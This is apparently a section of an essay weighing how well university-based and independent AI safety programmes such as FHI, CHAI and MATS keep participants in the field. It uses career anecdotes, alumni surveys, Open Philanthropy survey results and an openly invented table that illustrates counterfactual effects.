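Neel Nanda interned at FHI, DeepMind and CHAI in a single year. Before that, he had attended a summer camp on clearer thinking, joined the effective altruism group at Cambridge, and had a careers call with 80,000 Hours. He nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street in 2020, but decided to try AI safety first. After the three internships he joined Anthropic, where he found that interpretability suited him. FHI, DeepMind and CHAI could each count him as a success, so adding up their totals would count him three times.

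Nanda told Bergal that his work at FHI had almost no impact, and that CHAI was a poor fit and "a bit of a mess" because he was working remotely with an eight-hour time difference. DeepMind gave him a much clearer sense of AI safety as a career. But he said that talking to people in the field throughout the year had shown him that he had realistic job options, and the two university internships may have contributed to that even if the research achieved little.

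Catherine Brewer, who now makes grants in AI governance at Coefficient Giving, helped run events for Oxford's effective altruism group. Brewer then spent a summer at the Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative and later took a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had grown out of FHI. Brewer found the Centre's fellowship even more helpful than the summer in Cambridge, but thought that knowing people in Oxford who were already worried about AI had saved perhaps six months. Some AI Safety Camp alumni also went on to FHI or CHAI.

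FHI rejected Ryan Kidd, so he joined the trial round of MATS, which he has helped to lead since late 2022. If FHI had accepted him and he had gone on to a similar job, his career would have looked like evidence for the value of a university post. Bergal chose these stories from people she thinks are doing valuable work, so they cannot show how common such careers are.

### How higher retention can go with a smaller effect

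The numbers in this table are invented. Programme A is small and admits only people with strong research records and firm plans. Programme B is larger and takes many people who are unsure about the field.

| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 100 |
| Stayed in the field | 8 | 30 |
| Would have stayed without the programme | 7 | 10 |
| Stayed because of the programme | 1 | 20 |
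| Retention | 80% | 30% |
| Counterfactual effect | 10 percentage points | 20 percentage points |

The counterfactual effect is the share of participants who stayed in the field minus the share who would have stayed anyway. Programme A retained a much higher share than Programme B but added only one person to the field, while Programme B added 20. Programme B also had a larger effect per participant, so its larger size only partly explains the difference.

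Now suppose that only two of Programme A's participants would have stayed anyway. Its retention is still 80%, but its effect rises to 60 percentage points, three times that of Programme B. The comparison therefore depends on how many participants would have stayed anyway, which nobody can observe directly. FHI tried to estimate this by comparing its participants with people who had narrowly missed a place.

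This is why Arb Research's 7.9% for AI Safety Camp cannot be compared with the minimum of 37% for CHAI's interns. Arb Research was estimating the counterfactual effect, so it excluded people who already had relevant research experience. The CHAI figure measures retention and includes everyone with a confirmed post in the field, whatever their prior experience. Arb Research's method would probably exclude many of CHAI's 11 successes, especially from the early years, when CHAI expected most interns to have a PhD or be working towards one.

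The share of camp participants who had published something on AI or AI safety (48 of 101) is a closer match for CHAI's retention, but still a poor one, because someone can publish one paper and leave the field.

### What MATS alumni reported

MATS has published more about its alumni than CHAI, FHI or SERI, but it is not a clear example of a programme without a university affiliation. Its first survey covered the four rounds from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and for much of that time MATS was a collaboration with SERI.

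In early to mid 2024, MATS received replies from 72 alumni, a response rate of 46%. Of these, 49% had a job or internship in AI alignment or control (methods for limiting the harm a misaligned system could do) and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78% working on alignment. Only one respondent was working on making AI more capable, although two others reported such work after MATS had compiled the figures.

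The response rate implies about 157 alumni. Roughly 56 of those who replied were working on alignment, and 85 did not reply. Retention was therefore between 36%, if everyone who did not reply had left, and 90%, if they had all stayed. If only jobs and internships count, the minimum falls to about 22%.

MATS's minimum of 36% is almost the same as CHAI's 37%, but the two figures measure different things. CHAI's comes from searching for interns several years later, while the MATS alumni had all taken part within about two and a half years of the survey.

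MATS alumni valued people most. 82% of respondents said other scholars were the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 72% said the same of mentors. A university can provide both, and so can a nonprofit that rents an office in Berkeley.

A few alumni had regrets. One would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS and was unsure whether the change was for the better. Another came away feeling out of place in the field.

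Some scholars stay on for an extension after the main programme. MATS reports that five months after its spring 2024 extension, which had 36 scholars, 61% were working full-time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some related work. 22% were studying for PhDs, and 17% had not yet found a job. MATS alumni therefore study for PhDs too, although some had probably started before they joined, since 48% of scholars in the preceding main programme were students.

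A later survey, from the third quarter of 2025, received 123 replies, mostly from recent rounds that MATS ran independently. MATS (2026) used it in a review of how the programme selects people. The employment results are hard to interpret because the review's table shows 83 to 100% of respondents from each round at AI safety organisations, while its text gives 50 to 80% or more. For one round, the table shows 94% at AI safety organisations and 100% at leading AI companies, so the categories must overlap or contain mistakes.

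The answers about how MATS had helped are more useful. Alumni most often cited better research or technical skills (32 mentions), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). The text of the review wrongly ranks skills below connections. Many alumni of this mostly independent programme credited it with a better CV or a reference, benefits that a university post is supposed to bring.

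MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply, and treats the survey as an upper bound on the programme's effect.

### What people told Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy asked about 200 people in 2020, and 329 in 2023, what had most influenced their careers. Most worked, or seemed likely to work, on existential risk or similar problems. Eli Rose reports in *Introduction & Takeaways* that FHI was among the highest-scoring influences on several measures in 2020, while CFAR scored highly on only some of them.

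This result is weak evidence about FHI's scholars programme. Rose thought most of the influences dated from 2015 to 2018, and the first scholars arrived only in October 2018. The respondents must mostly have been thinking of FHI's research, its staff or its earlier posts. Open Philanthropy also mainly invited people whose careers it thought promising, so the survey included few people who had left the field.

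When respondents could name any four factors in their lives, fewer than 16 out of 217 named FHI, but it still ranked fifth among the organisations, people and writings that Rose counted, just behind CFAR. Rose split the credit for joint workshops equally between MIRI and CFAR, which shows how arbitrary such scores become when organisations work together. About a fifth of the respondents he checked gave inconsistent answers, rating one influence highest when they answered freely and another when they chose from a list. He published only the top ten of the 34 influences on that list, so CHAI's absence from the results means little.

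In 2023, nine people put FHI among their four main influences, and six named MATS. CHAI, SERI's summer fellowship and AI Safety Camp do not appear in Bergal's table, which includes influences named by as few as five people. But a programme with about eight places a year will get few mentions even if it changes the career of everyone who attends. Bergal also warns that Open Philanthropy found some respondents through organisations that run such programmes, and that people may have had Open Philanthropy's grantees in mind when they answered.

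Far more people, 82 of the 329, named a university group, usually a student society. In 2020 the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 40 to 55% of the credit respondents gave to local groups. Universities seem to have mattered a great deal as places where interested students met. A research centre can help students meet by giving talks and offering summer work, but they can also meet without one.

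### Whether universities keep people from more useful work

Even if a university keeps people in research, they might do more good elsewhere. Researchers at AI companies can work on the newest models, and MATS reports that building safety methods into those models is impossible to study from outside. One MATS alumnus planned to pause a PhD to join Anthropic. A doctorate is also slow. A five-year doctorate begun in 2024 will end in 2029, and the employers MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected AI to reduce demand for junior technical staff within two to five years.

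People who take a PhD often leave universities afterwards but keep working on AI safety, as most of the CHAI students who mentored the 2020 interns have done. Employers told MATS that they were short of senior researchers who could supervise others, and most of the technical organisations among them expected people who can start new lines of research to become more valuable. A good PhD gives practice at this, but several years at a company can too.

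Universities may also balance the influence of AI companies. One person quoted in *Survey of AI safety* thought that most AI safety fellowships act as internship programmes for the leading companies, and that the field should do more than that. Academics can usually choose their own subjects and publish criticism of a company without asking its permission.

This reply works best for students whose research is close to AI safety. One respondent to the 2024 MATS alumni survey had a postdoc on other topics and thought about alignment in their spare time. They had stayed in academia, but the postdoc took up most of the time they could have spent on AI safety.
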